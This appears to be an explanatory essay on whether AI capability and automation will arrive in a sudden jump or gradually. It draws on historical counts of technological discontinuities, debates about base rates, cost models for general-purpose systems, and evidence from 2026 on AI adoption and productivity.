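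There is no single threshold at which AI matches human ability and employers can replace people with machines. AI Impacts points out that people differ greatly in skill, and that a machine may be better than a given worker at some tasks and worse at others.

A related argument is that a machine must reach a minimum standard at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they may notice bicycles much better than human drivers do. AI Impacts answers that people can often use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers do with computer navigation. It admits that this doesn't always work, because a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

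### When sharing a cost produces a jump

Even if intelligence has no threshold, the way costs fall could cause a jump in automation. The engineer Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, discussed in Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), describes advanced AI as a collection of services. If developers had to build each service from scratch, automation would spread one task at a time. But a general model that they can adapt to many tasks could lower the cost of automating all of them at once.

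Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on one general system and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For n tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are:

separate systems: 1,000 × n

general system: 999 + n

The first task costs $1 trillion with either a special-purpose or a general-purpose system. A hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate special-purpose systems, but about $1.1 trillion with one general-purpose system.

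Suppose the developer spends $100 billion a year. With separate systems, it automates one task every ten years. With the general system, it automates its first task at the end of year 10 and its hundredth about a year later.

Cheap adaptation alone doesn't produce this jump. It also depends on the assumption that the general system is useless until the developer has spent the whole $999 billion. Suppose instead that partly general systems can do some of the tasks. The easiest task needs only a hundredth of the general investment, the next needs two hundredths, and so on. Each task then requires about $10 billion more of general development and $1 billion of adaptation:

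| End of year | Separate systems | General system, useless until complete | General system, useful along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 tasks | 0 tasks | 9 tasks |
| 5 | 0 tasks | 0 tasks | 45 tasks |
| 10 | 1 task | 1 task | 90 tasks |
| 11 | 1 task | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |

The last two columns involve the same total cost and finish at the same time, but only one has a jump.

Selling the partly general systems could also speed up progress. If each automated task earns $5 billion a year and the developer reinvests the money, it automates all 100 tasks in about four years instead of eleven. The pace increases throughout, with no sudden jump. The developer whose system is useless until complete can't speed up this way, because it has nothing to sell for the first ten years.

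Language models have so far been closer to the case in which a machine is useful before it is fully general. Companies sold access to GPT-3 and its successors while the models still made many mistakes, and customers used them for more work as they improved. Specialised models can remain worthwhile after a general one exists. A company may need a very capable model for broad management decisions, but save money by running a smaller one for translation.

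Automation could still be abrupt if most tasks need nearly the same level of ability. Suppose the hardest task needs 100,000 times as much training computation as the easiest. If developers quadrupled their computing each year and the efficiency of training rose sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, effective computing would grow 24-fold a year and cover the whole range in about 3.6 years. If the hardest task needed ten billion times as much, covering the range would take about 7.2 years.

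## What the historical record can and cannot show about AI

Arguments about thresholds depend on what intelligence is, which nobody has settled. A forecaster can try to avoid that question by counting how often past technologies jumped and assuming that AI is about as likely to do the same. Two projects that made such a count found that big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, though neither looked at how many tasks a machine could do.

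### AI Impacts' count

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain a jump.

They found 88 discontinuities, but only 20 were clear departures from the earlier trend, and only 14 of those were jumps of a century or more. These appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, and ten events caused them:

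| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached | 227 |
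| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

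A large jump on one measure doesn't always make a technology more useful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

The 1858 telegraph cable was a more useful invention, but it worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. The fastest ships crossed the Atlantic in a little over a week, so Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

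About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, clear jump. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of its total progress. AI Impacts treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because its researchers were looking for jumps.

### Sempere's wider survey

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. The list includes aviation, nuclear technology, condoms, candles and roller coasters. Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and judged whether its history contained a jump. Nineteen technologies seemed to have one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, which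 is 24 per cent of the list.

Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 technologies out of 50, which Sempere rounded up to about 10 per cent. The big jumps since 1750 came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later, so a technology that has a big jump has roughly a 1 per cent chance of it each year. For AI, Sempere raised these estimates to a 30 per cent chance of a large, clear jump at some point and, if there is one, a 2 per cent chance of it each year. Sempere admitted that these adjustments had no principled basis.

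A forecaster usually wants to know about a particular period, such as the decade in which AI becomes fully general. On Sempere's figures, the chance of a jump in any given decade is

0.3 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.055

or about 5 per cent. This assumes that the arrival of general AI is no more likely to cause a jump than any other stage of AI's history, which is exactly what people who expect a jump deny.

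Neither project measured generality. AI Impacts tracked quantities such as speed, size, temperature and cost. Sempere judged the overall progress of each field, rating the steam engine as a possible medium-sized jump and robotics as a possible small one, without counting the tasks that either could do. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in its two measures of AI, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, but both describe programs that did one job.

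### Why famous cases mislead

People remember technologies that changed suddenly, so a list of well-known inventions makes jumps look more common than they were. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 technologies had a big jump, and that 60 per cent of those 50 became famous but only 6 per cent of the other 950 did. Then 30 famous technologies would have a jump and 57 would not. A researcher who studied only the famous ones would find jumps in 34 per cent of them, although only 5 per cent of all 1,000 technologies had one.

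General-purpose machines that succeeded are also better known than those that failed, which distorts the history. Writers on AI often mention the computer, whose general-purpose design won, but seldom the home motor that Sears sold around 1918, which lost to appliances with built-in motors. A forecaster who knew only the computer would expect general-purpose machines to replace special-purpose ones much more reliably than they have.

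### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

Aeroplanes became faster fairly steadily after 1903, but none could fly across the Atlantic non-stop until 1919, so their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. The first aeroplane to make the flight was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Sixteen years of gradual improvement therefore changed the record all at once, by as much as 351 years of progress at the previous rate would have.

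AI could similarly appear to jump once it can do every part of a job, but a forecaster who tracked the parts separately could predict this. Grace points out that the jump in missile speed was also predictable. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so anyone watching rockets improve could have known that the first missile to cross would be much faster than any aeroplane.

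Narrow measures also jump more often. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. People may sacrifice a lot to improve one feature, as the makers of the Paris Gun did when they gave up accuracy for range.

GPT-3 shows the same problem in AI. Sempere thought it might have been a discontinuity for language models, but readers replied that its success at predicting text followed the existing trend. Its size was more unusual. The largest models had grown from 1.5 billion weights to 17 billion in about a year, and GPT-3 reached 175 billion four months later. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken nearly a year, so GPT-3 reached its size seven or eight months early. Neither measure puts GPT-3 anywhere near ten years ahead of the trend, but these measures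 don't show how much the range of tasks grew.

### Cases that share a cause

The ten events provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Four come from trends in how fast people, messages or weapons crossed the Atlantic. The two telegraph cables used the same technology, and the *Great Eastern*, which is also one of the ten, laid the 1866 cable.

General-purpose machines are also closely related. Electric motors took over the shafts that steam engines had turned, microprocessors copied the design of earlier computers, and AI runs on chips that descend from both. If one of these changes was gradual, the others may have been gradual for the same reason.

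A rough formula shows how much this matters. If n cases all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Seven cases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.75. Suppose none of the seven had a jump. If they were independent, this would be fairly strong evidence against any chance of a jump above 35 per cent, because a higher chance would produce seven smooth histories in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. With only 1.75 independent cases, the same test rules out only chances above 82 per cent. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but a handful of related histories clearly can't support a confident forecast.

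### Deciding which machines were forerunners

People often recognise a forerunner only after its successor works. In 1750 people had little reason to see an engine that pumped water onto a wheel as an early mill engine, but once Watt's engines drove mills directly, it looked like an intermediate step. Historians who search hard enough can nearly always find such steps, so past changes may look smoother now than they did at the time.

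One reader of Sempere's survey argued that this makes the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI risk, and suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. European ships improved gradually for their builders, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that 12 of the 50 technologies still had big jumps, so looking for forerunners had not explained away every jump.

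The problem of forerunners also came up in a long written debate in 2021, in which Yudkowsky, Christiano and several other people who work on AI disagreed about how to apply the Wright brothers' first powered flight to AI. According to a summary by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who took part, Yudkowsky thought that the Wrights' aeroplane could simply start flying without any precedent, and that an AI system could become general in the same way. Soares wrote that Christiano thought AI had already had its first flight, with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and was now going through the kind of slow improvements that made aeroplanes commercially useful.

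Both sides accept the same facts about 1903. They disagree about which AI system corresponds to the Wrights' aeroplane, and more research on aviation cannot settle that.

People can also disagree about the historical events themselves. Sempere counted the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, as a plausible big jump. Critics objected that it was at first slower and less reliable than the transistors it later replaced. Nordhaus's figures show that the pace at which computing became cheaper barely changed around 1959, when the MOSFET was invented.

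### How much weight a base rate deserves

In the 2021 debate, the AI researcher Rohin Shah started from the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among similar cases. Other technologies seldom make extreme jumps, so he began with a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would, and he saw nothing about AI that should change this much. Rob Bensinger, who also works on AI risk, replied that someone standing in a bookshop shouldn't doubt that it sells books just because most shops don't. Humans have already shown what general intelligence can do, so he thinks the record of steamships and telescopes is largely irrelevant.

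Nuclear weapons are the best historical support for Bensinger's comparison. Measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy splitting an atom could release, which could not have been predicted from the slow improvement of chemical explosives. Specific knowledge of how a technology works can therefore outweigh the historical base rate. But Bensinger's comparison needs similar knowledge about general intelligence, and the human example shows only that great ability is possible, not how quickly machines will reach it.

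A 5 per cent chance of a jump means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not changes the odds to 3 to 19, or a chance of about 14 per cent. The evidence would have to be 19 times as likely to raise the chance to a half. AI Impacts also starts from a low chance and finds the arguments that AI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

The choice of comparison can matter even more. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with the past fifty years of computing for its continuity. Each comparison may be reasonable for its purpose, but they imply very different speeds, since nuclear weapons arrived abruptly and steam changed the economy slowly.

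### How AI differs from earlier machines

Makers of steam engines and motors had to build and deliver each one. An AI company can copy a finished model in minutes, and customers reach it through phones and computers they already own. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half. But each answer uses computing power, so companies still have to build data centres as demand grows.

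AI can also help design its successors. Earlier machines did this only indirectly. Steam engines, for instance, drained the mines that produced their fuel, but they couldn't help design a better condenser. If AI takes over enough research, progress could speed up in a way that the history of earlier machines doesn't capture. According to Google, this effect was still small at the company in October 2026.

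Research may also be getting harder. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double that often to keep progress steady. AI could probably increase research effort much faster than that in fields that depend mainly on thinking and computing. It would help less where researchers have to wait for factories, experiments or patients.

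Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for finding the molecule and eight for trials and approval. If AI made the search ten times faster, the whole process would still take 8.2 years. AI could shorten the rest by designing better trials, but if a trial has to follow patients for five years, its full results will take at least that long. Companies face similar delays when they have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts or satisfy a regulator.

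### Sudden arrival and explosive growth afterwards

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two claims that are often both called an AI jump: "sudden emergence", a jump to general AI from much weaker systems, and an "explosive aftermath", in which AI's abilities increase extremely fast once general AI exists. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes the distinction as one between a discontinuity to general AI and a discontinuity from it.

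How abruptly general AI arrives and how quickly it improves afterwards are separate questions. It might arrive through many small improvements and then start improving itself very quickly, so a gradual arrival would not guarantee that people had much time afterwards. It might also arrive suddenly and then improve slowly because each further advance needs a new data centre.

Past technologies provide some evidence that jumps and faster progress go together. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Progress can also speed up without a clear jump, as it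 did after 1945, when the price of computing began to fall much faster.

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually and in stages. But if AI replaced human labour in most fields, Garfinkel thinks the closest comparisons would be the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. On that view, the delays seen with steam engines and electric motors are a reasonable guide to AI as a tool, but a much weaker one to AI that can do most of the work itself.

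### Slow diffusion and the evidence of 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own obstacles. For example, a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of electric factories and expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

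Their argument is compatible with many people trying AI quickly. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. But most used it rarely, and its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Use and spending have since grown very fast. More than a billion people now use AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. By comparison, some sixteen years after electric motors were first used in a factory, they supplied about 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machines.

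The effect on productivity is much less clear. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, but calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The revenue figures help to explain why. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of it. Even if customers gained five times what they paid these two companies, their gain would be less than 0.5 per cent of world output.

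Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore looks weak as a forecast of how quickly people would start using and paying for AI, but it still fits the evidence on productivity. The delay in productivity gains is hard to interpret after so few years. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity after a lag, but that the lag was long only for steam and electricity. If AI follows information technology, the lag could be much shorter than it was for those two. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also expects the full effect to take time and to depend on how organisations and governments respond.

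Fast adoption doesn't show how long a productivity gain will last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions such as the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everyone has one, from general-purpose technologies, which raise it for longer. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future depend more on how people read history than on technical facts. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or slow down.

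The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis draw opposite predictions from the same history. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but thinks new technologies keep replacing old ones, so overall progress grows exponentially. Modis thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve and will level off.

Early data can hardly distinguish these views. On a simple S-curve with ceiling K, the growth rate is

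a × (1 − N/K)

where N is the current level and a is the growth rate at the very start. On an exponential curve, the growth rate stays at a. When progress has reached 5 per cent of the ceiling, the two rates differ by only a twentieth, and most historical records are too rough to show that. Estimates of the ceiling are often wrong as well. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and still rising. Enthusiasts have made similar mistakes. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become practically vertical by 2025.

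Fisher and Severini are right that no curve through past data can settle what happens next, but they go too far in suggesting that the main questions may have no answer. Some of those questions have become easier to test since they wrote. For example, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns by imitating people will not do better than people, but in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

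Those results don't refute Acemoglu, whose argument was about tasks without good information about what counts as success. A computer can check a proof, so AI can learn from its own attempts. Management has no such check, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.
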